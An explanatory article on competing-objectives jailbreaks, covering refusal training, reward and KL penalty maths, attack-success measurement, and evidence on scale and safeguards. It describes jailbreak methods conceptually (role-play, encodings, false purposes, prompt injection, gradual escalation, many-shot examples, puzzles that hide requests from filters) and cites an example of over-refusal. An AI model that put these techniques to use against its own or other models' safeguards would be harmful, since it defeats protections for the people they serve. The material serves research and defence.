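# Competing-objectives jailbreaks: how pressure to be helpful and finish tasks weakens refusals

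## How chat models learn both to help and to refuse

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model that its developers have trained to answer people in conversation. They also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a poisoning. Both behaviours come from the same training process and the same weights, and they can conflict when the model replies. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work through mismatched generalisation, where the model can handle a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. Others work through competing objectives, where the training to help, follow instructions or continue a text outweighs the training to refuse.

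### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts a neural network's weights so that it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), someone asks a base model for the capital of France. The model may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since a list of questions is a plausible continuation.

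Pretraining text includes harmful material. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) showed under simplifying assumptions that a model that fits this text well will also reproduce the harmful part on direct request, unless that part is a vanishingly small share of the text. Refusal therefore has to be trained later, into a model that already has the harmful knowledge.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The prediction task stays the same, but the text now consists of example conversations, and only the assistant's words count towards the loss, so the network learns to write replies rather than questions. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, while Tülu 3, an open 2024 recipe, used about a million. Developers can teach refusals at this stage by including examples that pair a harmful request with a reply that declines it.

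### The reward and the reference model

Imitation shows the network good replies but not what makes one reply better than another. So annotators compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred reply higher. In the usual version, the probability that an annotator prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the annotators favour a refusal over a harmful answer, the reward model learns that preference too, so a single score has to reflect both usefulness and safety.

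Reinforcement learning uses this number. In the pipeline that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, the developer freezes a copy of an earlier model, usually the fine-tuned one, and then changes the weights of the working copy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

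- $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, and $y$ is a reply that the model in training produces to it.
- $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is that model's probability distribution over replies; $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward for the reply, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many prompts and replies.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, known as the reference model.
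- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two distributions have drifted apart. In practice the developer samples replies from the model in training and averages $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The result is zero when the models agree and large when the new model favours replies that the reference model found unlikely.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

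Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training can exploit the reward model's errors if the developer maximises the learned score alone. Lambert's examples of this are repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters.

The penalty also limits how far training can suppress harmful replies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the optimal solution to this objective as one that "tilts the reference policy toward high-reward responses". It multiplies each reply's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the reference model answers a harmful question half the time and refuses it the other half, and the refusal earns $4.6\beta$ more reward. Since $e^{-4.6}$ is about 0.01, the trained model still gives the harmful answer roughly once in a hundred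 tries. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but it is clear enough that a finite reward makes harmful replies rare without eliminating them.

Su and colleagues consider this a flaw in the method. They instead compute the penalty for a harmful prompt against the reference model's response to a safer version of that prompt. They tested this change with a variant of the objective that needs no separate reward model, and the average success rate of a set of attacks on one benchmark fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. The gain is modest, so the reference model probably explains only part of the weakness.

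### Rewards from written rules

Besides preferences, reward can come from a program that checks the answer, which is often possible for tasks such as mathematics and code. Developers spend a growing share of their computing power on this kind of training. The reward favours finishing the task and, on its own, does not teach the model when to decline one. For safety, developers write policies. Anthropic (2026) says the post-training of its current Claude models aims to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits a written document, Claude's constitution.

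OpenAI has published a method in more detail. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training they used for GPT-5. During fine-tuning, a reasoning model receives the prompt together with the safety policy for its category, reasons about the policy and answers. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. The new model then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy text removed from the prompt, so it has to learn the policy instead of reading it. In the reinforcement-learning stage, graders give each reply a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

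$$r = h\cdot s$$

To illustrate with made-up numbers, a thorough answer to a dangerous request has $s=0$, so its reward is 0 however useful it is. A bare refusal might have $s=1$ and $h=0.2$, for a reward of 0.2. A refusal that gives a reason and offers a legitimate alternative might reach 0.7. Multiplying the scores prevents high helpfulness from making up for a severe violation, as it could if the scores were added.

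Here, "objective" means a training signal, such as the prediction loss or the reward above, and by extension the tendency that signal leaves in the weights. No reward model scores the conversation when a finished model replies to a user. The model produces probabilities for the next token, and training has pushed some of these towards helping and others towards declining. "Competing objectives" describes these pushes, whether or not the model wants anything.

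### One question in different settings

If a carer sorting an elderly parent's pills asks which common medicines are dangerous to take together, a chat model should answer fully. It should refuse the same question if the person asking has just said they plan to make a housemate ill.

A *refusal* is a reply that declines the request and gives no harmful help with it. Naming a dangerous combination for the person with the plan is *harmful compliance*, even if the reply includes a warning. Turning the carer away is *over-refusal*, which means declining an acceptable request. Lambert recalls a well-known example from 2023, when Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to kill all Python processes on a server (that is, to stop some running programs) on the grounds that it should not recommend harming processes.

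The model often cannot know who is asking. A *safe completion* gives as much help as safety allows, instead of a flat yes or no. Here it might explain which kinds of medicine interact and why, suggest a pharmacist, and leave out amounts. Yuan and colleagues argue that training on refusals alone handles such cases badly because it ties the model's behaviour to how a request sounds. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two questions that asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. In their comparison on a sample of about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, training on safe completions made replies to such ambiguous requests safer and left safety on openly malicious requests about the same. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, although the comparison held the architecture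 and the rest of the training fixed.

In the medicines example, a *jailbreak* is any wording or surrounding context that gets the would-be poisoner an answer. Su and colleagues hold the harmful subject fixed, let the rest of the prompt vary, and count a prompt as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful replies reaches some small threshold $p$. At that threshold, an attacker needs about $1/p$ tries to get a harmful reply.

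### Turns, contexts and agents

A *turn* is one message in a conversation, from the user or the assistant. The *context* is all the input the model has when it produces the next token: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), all the turns so far, and any documents or search results. Software joins these into one long sequence, with special markers showing where each message begins and who sent it. A user's explanation from ten turns ago, true or false, is therefore part of the input to the current reply, as are the model's own earlier answers.

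An *agent* is a model that takes actions as well as answering, such as running code or operating a website. The results of each action are added to the context, so over a long task the model works mostly from material that no user typed.

Safety training has tended to focus on short exchanges, partly because of its mathematical set-up. In the standard version, as Lambert describes it, each episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and the reply does not affect the next prompt. The prompt $x$ can include earlier turns, but the reward for a reply does not depend on where the conversation goes afterwards. A slightly too generous answer therefore receives no extra penalty if it makes a worse request easier a few turns later.

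The other reason is that it is much easier to collect preferences on the final message only. To collect them over a long conversation, a developer has to keep a model running while the annotator writes, and the conversation cannot continue until someone chooses between the replies. Researchers have also asked whether the person who writes the messages should judge the replies, since people tend to like being agreed with.

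Tests have had a similar slant. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Useless but Safe?* that a single-turn test gives the same score to a model that always keeps refusing and one that refuses sensibly, then adapts to an honest explanation. Developers now test longer conversations too. In tests of election-related misuse, Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful single requests, and appropriately throughout 98% to 99% of conversations in which a simulated user kept trying. The conversation figure for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, was 87% to 93%.

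### Judges and attack success rates

Such figures depend on which replies are counted as failures. When there are thousands of replies, a program called a *judge* usually decides. It takes a request and a reply and returns 1 for harmful compliance or 0 otherwise. The crudest judges search for stock refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a success for the attacker. Others are classifiers trained on labelled replies, or general language models given written instructions.

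StrongREJECT, a widely used set of instructions, asks a language model whether the reply refuses ($r=1$ if so, 0 if not) and how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $s$ and $c$ now stand for specificity and convincingness. A refusal scores 0. A reply with a 4 on both scales scores 0.75, and a study might count anything above 0.5 as a success.

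The *attack success rate* is then a share, though studies differ on what it is a share of. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average over all attempts from the share of harmful goals for which any of $N$ attempts works, and from the share for which any of several variants of an attack works. For the share of goals, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write

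$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some attempt } t\le K \text{ has } J(q_i,y_{it})=1\big]$$

where $q_i$ is one of $n$ goals, $y_{it}$ is the reply on attempt $t$, $J$ is the judge and $K$ is the number of attempts allowed. The bracket contributes 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the attempt budget $K$, the number of tries allowed per request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. A model that gives way on 1% of attempts will give way at least once in 90 attempts about 60% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but allowed the first 392 sampled replies per goal and the second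 only one. They also sent unaltered requests to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of them.

The choice of judge can change reported success rates just as much. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for one family of attacks using phrase matching, but 2.7% using a language model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. They read 50 of the supposed successes and found that 31 only translated the request. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) likewise concludes, from experiments on smaller models, that a reported rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

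Better judges still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. The best one, which breaks a request into sub-questions and scores each, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 replies and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. The team that built this judge also built that set of replies, but the judge also came first on a second set, which left out plain refusals. On the second set, about a third of the successes reported by a judge that gives a single overall verdict were not successes according to the human labels.

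Errors of this size matter most when a model is fairly safe. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With a true rate of 2%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5.8%, the study would report about 7.5%, most of it error. Plain refusals are easier to label than the replies in Mu's test sets, so the distortion is probably smaller in practice, but it doesn't vanish. It can also differ between models: Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two equally vulnerable systems come out at 46% and 60%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both.

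If one study reports a success rate of 40% and another reports 10%, the difference may come from the judge, the number of attempts or the choice of goals rather than from how safe the models are. Comparisons within a single study that keep these factors the same are more reliable.

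## What it means for training objectives to compete

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) introduced the term "competing objectives" in *Jailbroken*. Jailbreaks had been circulating online since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but nobody had explained systematically why they worked. Wei and colleagues offered two explanations, which they called hypotheses because they had no access to the weights or training data of the models they tested.

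### Two explanations for jailbreaks

Developers train a chat model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and usually a single reply can do all three. In a competing-objectives jailbreak, the context makes that impossible. A user might pair a harmful request with an instruction that is harmless in itself but hard to follow while refusing. Training penalises a model for ignoring harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow this one. Pretraining then makes a refusal even less likely, since text that starts out cooperative rarely turns into a refusal halfway through.

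Mismatched generalisation can make refusals fail without this pressure. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may be able to read and answer a request in a form that its safety examples never included, such as encoded text. It then responds as it would to a harmless request.

Wei and colleagues ran a control to check that the conflict between objectives mattered, not just the strangeness of the prompt. They reversed one set of added instructions that made refusing harder, which produced a prompt of similar length and oddity but without the conflict. The original instructions worked on 25% of harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 16% of those to Anthropic's Claude v1.3, while the reversed instructions worked on none.

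### What they found in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, so the models' training had probably already targeted similar requests. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude v1.3 answered none. The most effective attacks combined several simpler ones, exploiting both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. The best attack on each model worked on 94% of the requests for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against each model.

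They then tried the three strongest attacks on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3.

Wei and colleagues labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate or useless. A stricter judge, such as StrongREJECT, might have produced lower figures. The "at least one" figures also allow many attempts per request. But the gap between plain and altered requests is far too large for labelling choices to explain. These results come from models of early 2023, and the leading models of 2026 resist fixed attacks like these much better.

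### Cases near the border

Many prompts, including role-play, are harder to classify than an encoded request. In role-play, a user asks the model to answer as a character who ignores the model's rules. Wei and colleagues treat the popular versions as competing objectives because they rely on detailed instructions for playing the part. The most effective of these worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but on none to Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, and the model refused even a harmless control request in the same framing. If more training on one kind of input can stop the attack, then role-play probably works partly because safety training included too few such inputs, as well as because objectives compete.

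A request in a rare language exploits mismatched generalisation, provided that the model knows the language well enough to help. Translating the request gives the model no added reason to comply. If the model barely understands the language, its reply will be useless to the attacker, and the attempt doesn't really test the safety training.

Lies about the user's purpose are harder to classify. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies claims such as "for research" under competing objectives because they strengthen the pressure to help. But a stated purpose can also change which reply is right. A would-be poisoner who poses as a carer sends the same words as a real carer, who should get an answer. If the model answers the poisoner, the lie has worked as a jailbreak, but the model has acted reasonably on false information rather than let one objective override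 another. The term "competing objectives" fits better when the model should refuse regardless of purpose but answers anyway because of the claim.

Prompt injection hides instructions in a document that the model reads. For example, an agent might open a web page for a user that contains a command from a stranger. The model faces the same pressure to follow instructions as in other competing-objectives cases, but the user may have asked for nothing harmful, and the main question is whose instructions the model should follow. If the command asks for something harmful, one can test the model by moving the command into the user's own message. A model that refuses it there but obeys it in the document probably had safety training that covered little besides user messages.

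Some attacks fit neither explanation well. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a group for mixed attacks and another for adversarial robustness, which is a model's resistance to inputs optimised to make it fail. The mixed group may be the most important in practice, given how well combinations worked in 2023.

### Why a context can tip the balance

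The training objective from the previous section gives "competing" a more exact meaning. Its optimal solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

Now sort the replies to a harmful request into refusals $R$ and compliant answers $C$. For simplicity, suppose that all refusals earn the same reward $r_R$, all compliant answers earn $r_C$, and there are no other replies. Dividing the probability of $R$ by the probability of $C$ removes $Z(x)$ and leaves the odds of refusing:

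$$\frac{\pi^*(R\mid x)}{\pi^*(C\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(R\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C\mid x)}\;e^{m/\beta},\qquad m=r_R-r_C$$

The odds of refusing are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward margin $m$. The reference odds result from pretraining and training to follow instructions, while the margin reflects what the reward added.

Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request once for every nine times it complies, the margin is 2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The factor is $e^{2/0.5}=e^{4}$, or about 54.6, so the odds of refusing rise from $1/9$ to $54.6/9\approx 6.1$, which is a refusal rate of about 86%.

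Next, someone wraps the same request in a context that multiplies the reference model's odds of complying rather than refusing by 20. The model's weights don't change, and the reward still favors refusal by a margin of 2. But the odds of refusing fall to $6.1/20\approx 0.3$, and the refusal rate drops to about 23%. A long conversation can shift the odds in the same way, a little with each turn.

To restore the 86% refusal rate, training would have to raise the margin for the wrapped prompt from 2 to about 3.5. The developer could instead weaken the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.25 and the margin still at 2, the model would refuse the wrapped prompt about 94% of the time. But a weaker penalty also gives training more room to exploit the reward model's errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting loss grows exponentially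 with both the size of those errors and $1/\beta$.

Mismatched generalisation fits the same formula, except that the margin changes instead of the reference odds. If the reference odds stay at 1 to 9, but safety training carries over so poorly to an unusual encoding that the effective margin there is 0.5, the refusal rate is again about 23%. The failure responsible therefore can't be identified from a low refusal rate alone.

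*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) starts from the fact that any fine-tuned model is optimal for some reward, which researchers can recover by comparing the model's probabilities with those of the reference model. On this view, a jailbreak is an input for which this implied reward favours the wrong reply. With the weights of both models, a researcher could in principle measure each term on a clean prompt and on its wrapped version, and see which term changed. Wei and colleagues could not do this with GPT-4 or Claude without access to the weights.

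The 86% and 23% figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how real models will behave, because trained models only approximate the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three widely used training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) with the theoretical best on a safety task and a summarisation task, and all three fell well short of it. Training also covers only a sample of prompts, so a model isn't guaranteed to follow the formula in new contexts.

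Still, the formula suggests a testable prediction. If a context mostly multiplies the odds of harmful compliance, it should multiply them by a similar factor across models, even if the models start from very different levels of safety. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent twelve models 400 harmful requests each, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak prompts multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 6 to 18.

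| Model | Plain requests | Wrapped requests | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 25.4% | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 9.4% | 6 |

The wrapping looks more than five times as damaging to the smallest Qwen model as to the largest when measured in percentage points (59 against 11), but only a little over twice as damaging when measured in odds. The lowest rates are uncertain, because all the successes on plain requests to the safest models could be errors if the judge wrongly flagged more than about 1.8% of harmless replies.

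*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports a related result for contexts that mix text and images. Its model adds up the evidence from each part of the context on the log-odds scale, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds. The model accurately predicted attack success on combinations it had not been fitted to. Both results are consistent with the idea that context shifts the odds, but neither shows that the penalty for leaving the reference model is the reason, since other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

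### A statistical case that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that training finds the optimum. They split each prompt into a concept, which is what it asks about, and a query, which is how it asks. Their argument needs three main assumptions:

- The concept alone settles which replies are possible. The query only changes how likely each one is.
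- Safety training makes harmful replies less likely but does not remove them from the set of possible replies, and nearly all the replies in that set make sense.
- By rewording the query, an attacker can shift the model's probabilities by a distance $\varepsilon$ towards harmful replies.

As before, a jailbreak succeeds when the total probability of harmful replies reaches a threshold $p$. Su and colleagues prove that the chance that training produces a model with a jailbreak for a given harmful concept is at least

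$$1-\gamma_s\Big(1-\Phi\big(a+\sqrt{n-1}\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),\qquad a\approx\frac{h-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible replies and $h$ is the number of harmful ones. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which approaches 1 as its input grows. $\gamma_s$ measures how tightly training clusters results in the safe region, compared with an even spread over every possible set of probabilities.

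With 1,001 possible replies, 50 of them harmful, and a threshold of 1%, $a$ is about 12. This puts $\Phi$ so close to 1 that the bound is also close to 1, unless $\gamma_s$ is extremely large. Su and colleagues argue that real cases are worse, because a harmful answer can be written in very many ways and developers can write only a limited number of safe ones.

With a thousand possible replies, $\gamma_s$ can be astronomically large, because a training method that reliably lands in one small, very safe region is extremely far from an even spread. The bound can then fall below zero, where it rules nothing out. The result also assumes a value for the attacker's reach $\varepsilon$, although how far rewording can move a model is much of what we want to know. So "unavoidable", the word Su and colleagues use for their theorem, is too strong for any particular model.

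The assumption about concepts is also a problem because it makes harm depend only on the subject of a request, and the carer and the poisoner ask about the same subject. Su and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness depends on context and that their framework may not fully cover conversations with several turns.

Their proposed fix, which gives the reference model a safer version $x_s$ of each harmful prompt $x$, changes the reference odds. The optimum becomes

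$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_s)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the worked example, suppose the safer version raises the reference odds of refusing from 1:9 to 1:1. The model would then refuse the clean prompt about 98% of the time. If a context still multiplied the odds of compliance by 20, the model would refuse about 73% of the time, instead of 23%.

Su and colleagues made the safer version by putting a sentence about responsible behaviour in front of the harmful request. The modest drop in average attack success mentioned earlier came from the best of four such sentences. The worst left the average at 41.9%, practically the same as the 42.0% without the change. Putting the best sentence in front of every training prompt, including harmless ones, raised the average to 43.3%. The method therefore depends on a reliable way to tell harmful training prompts from harmless ones.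 The method reduced helpfulness only slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6 on a ten-point benchmark.

### Would larger models fix it?

Wei and colleagues also argued that building larger models would not solve the problem:

1. Competition comes from the training objective, which trades safety against staying close to an earlier model. The objective contains this trade-off whatever the model's size.
2. Larger models can handle more kinds of input, and safety training does not automatically extend to the new ones.
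3. Scaling up therefore fixes neither failure by itself, and may make mismatched generalisation worse.
4. A safeguard that is less capable than the model will miss harm in inputs that only the model can read.
5. Safeguards therefore probably need to be as sophisticated as the model. Wei and colleagues call this *safety-capability parity*.

As evidence of the trade-off, they pointed to InstructGPT's training objective, which penalises distance from the earlier model and also rewards the network for continuing to predict pretraining text well. To support the claim about new inputs, they compared GPT-4 with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of an encoded version of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not decode them. Role-play, by contrast, worked better on the smaller model.

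### What later results say about size

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading models, found that a model's capability is only weakly related to how well it resists attacks. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, scores on a hard science benchmark accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2=0.097$). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, AISI researcher Davies attributed most of the improvement in robustness to developers' effort, though he recalled that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to resist. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, for one leading system, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

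Comparisons within a model family are more informative than comparisons between companies, whose models differ in the effort behind them as well as in size. In Pal's tests, the success rate of wrapped requests fell from 65.6% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 17.4% on a 70-billion-parameter one, and the Qwen2.5 family showed a similar drop. This is evidence that scale helps, but Pal ran the small models in compressed form on a free cloud graphics chip and the large ones through a hosting service, which may explain some of the gap.

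Other studies found different patterns. In *JailBound* (2026), attack success peaked at 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters in three model families. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that the success rate of one optimised attack rose from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in safety training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) mostly studied models that they had fine-tuned to classify text, with no safety training. Larger models were often, but not reliably, harder to attack. On a spam-detection task, one model was more vulnerable than another less than a fiftieth of its size. When the researchers trained the models on examples of attacks, the larger ones learned more from each example but needed more computing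 power for the same gain. It seems that larger models benefit more from safety training but still need it.

How well a model resists jailbreaks also depends on how capable the attacker is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker, but more capable models were also better attackers. A more capable model may therefore be safer against today's attackers but lose that advantage when they get access to an equally capable model.

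The claim that scale alone is not enough has held up well. The evidence for a trade-off in the training objective is less direct. Such a trade-off fits Pal's finding that wrapping raised the odds of harmful compliance several times at every model size, but Pal's prompts mixed many kinds of attack and did not isolate competing objectives. The warning that scale could make things worse has proved correct for some attacks but not others.

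In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) estimated that by mid-2026 the cost of reliably jailbreaking a leading model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold across the four models it tested, each from a different developer. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but every attack it ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. It estimated that a universal jailbreak for either of those two would cost at least $14,000. According to the accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), developers could meet its minimum standard with publicly described defences that several companies already use.

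Those defences include separate classifiers and further safety training, so a strong result for a whole system does not show how well the model's own refusals hold. Even the best systems can still be jailbroken. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed templates almost never worked on either model, but the strongest of the attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded in roughly 5% to 9% of attempts.

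Wei and colleagues suspected that fully removing the competition would mean bringing human values into pretraining. In the odds formula, that would improve the reference odds before any reward applied. AISI reports early evidence for a related approach, removing certain harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous skill. It is not yet clear how precisely this can work.

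### Must safeguards match the model?

Parity matters in practice because, as AISI notes, a weaker monitor can miss harm when an attacker and a model converse in a language or encoding that the monitor does not understand.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it guards can protect every possible model. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool, which are quick to write but take a known, fairly long time to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle and makes the prompt look ordinary. The model has time to solve the puzzle and obey the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it and so cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe. It also relies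 on a special model that Ball and colleagues built to solve the puzzles and follow the hidden requests. They admit that this model may be contrived, and their result leaves open how well a filter can protect the models people actually use.

Experiments suggest that a useful safeguard can be much smaller than the model it protects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity during a conversation. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When every system was set to block 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, the best probe performed nearly as well as small separate language models fine-tuned for the same task. Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better still, because their mistakes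 overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

This counts against parity if parity means that a safeguard must be as large as the model. It is compatible with a looser reading, in which the safeguard needs access to whatever the model has extracted from the input. A probe does not have to decode an unusual input itself, because the model has already decoded it. Ball and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, since it applies to filters without access to the model's internals.

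## Gradual escalation, persistence and prompt length told apart

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) recounts two results from 2024 that drew attention to long contexts. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan used an attack called Crescendo and found that gradual escalation raises harmful compliance. Anil and colleagues found that including hundreds of examples of compliance in the prompt also raises it.

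A long conversation that ends in harmful compliance differs from a single refused request in several ways at once. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tested models in mental-health conversations. Pilot runs suggested that models tend to refuse an extreme request made at the start but give unacceptable responses more often late in a conversation that builds up slowly, so the researchers made every conversation escalate. By the later turns, however, the requests were more severe, the text was longer and the simulated user had had more chances, so any of these could explain the late failures.

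### Five ingredients

| Ingredient | Meaning | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More text before the final request | Neutral filler of the same length |
| Examples of compliance | Exchanges in the context that show an assistant answering harmful requests | Equally long examples in which the assistant refuses |
| Attempts | More chances to get a harmful reply | The same number of independent tries at the plain request |
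| Rising severity | Requests that start mild and grow more harmful | The same number of turns at a constant severity, then the same final request |
| Precedent | The model's own earlier replies | The same user messages, with the earlier replies replaced by refusals or neutral text |

Examples and precedent overlap because the software joins all turns into one sequence. A reply that a researcher wrote and marked as the assistant's therefore reaches the model in the same form as one the model gave. This lets researchers change the earlier replies in an experiment and keep everything else the same.

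### What repetition alone can do

By the formula for repeated attempts given earlier, $k$ independent tries that each succeed with probability $p$ produce at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=5\%$ and $k=10$, this gives $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$. So a ten-turn attack could succeed about eight times as often as a single request even if nothing in the conversation weakened the model's refusals. This is the resampling objection to reports that multi-turn attacks work better.

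To allow for an effect of history, let the probability of success on turn $t$ be $p_t$, given that the earlier turns failed. The chance of at least one success becomes

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{k}(1-p_t)$$

Suppose escalation works, and $p_t$ climbs steadily from 1% on the first turn to 10% on the tenth. The chance of at least one success over the ten turns is then 43.5%. With a constant 5.5% on every turn, the same average, it is 43.2%. Researchers can therefore tell almost nothing from the overall success rate about whether the refusals weakened. They need the success rate at each turn, or a baseline that gives the plain request just as many tries.

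The 40% figure also assumes that every request has the same 5% chance of success on each try. If one request in twenty always works and the other nineteen never do, the average is still 5%, but more tries don't increase the share of requests that succeed at least once. Real sets of requests fall somewhere in between. For example, when Chouldechova and colleagues raised the randomness of two small Llama 2 models, the success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one.

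Repeating a request can greatly increase the chance of a harmful reply. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model. A judge following the StrongREJECT instructions found no successes with one reply per request, but at least one success for half of the requests with 100 replies each, at the default randomness of a popular program for running models. An informal check by hand put that share at about 42%. In a separate experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues got an 83% success rate from 50 tries at each of 160 other unaltered requests, using only the smaller of their two Llama 2 models. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

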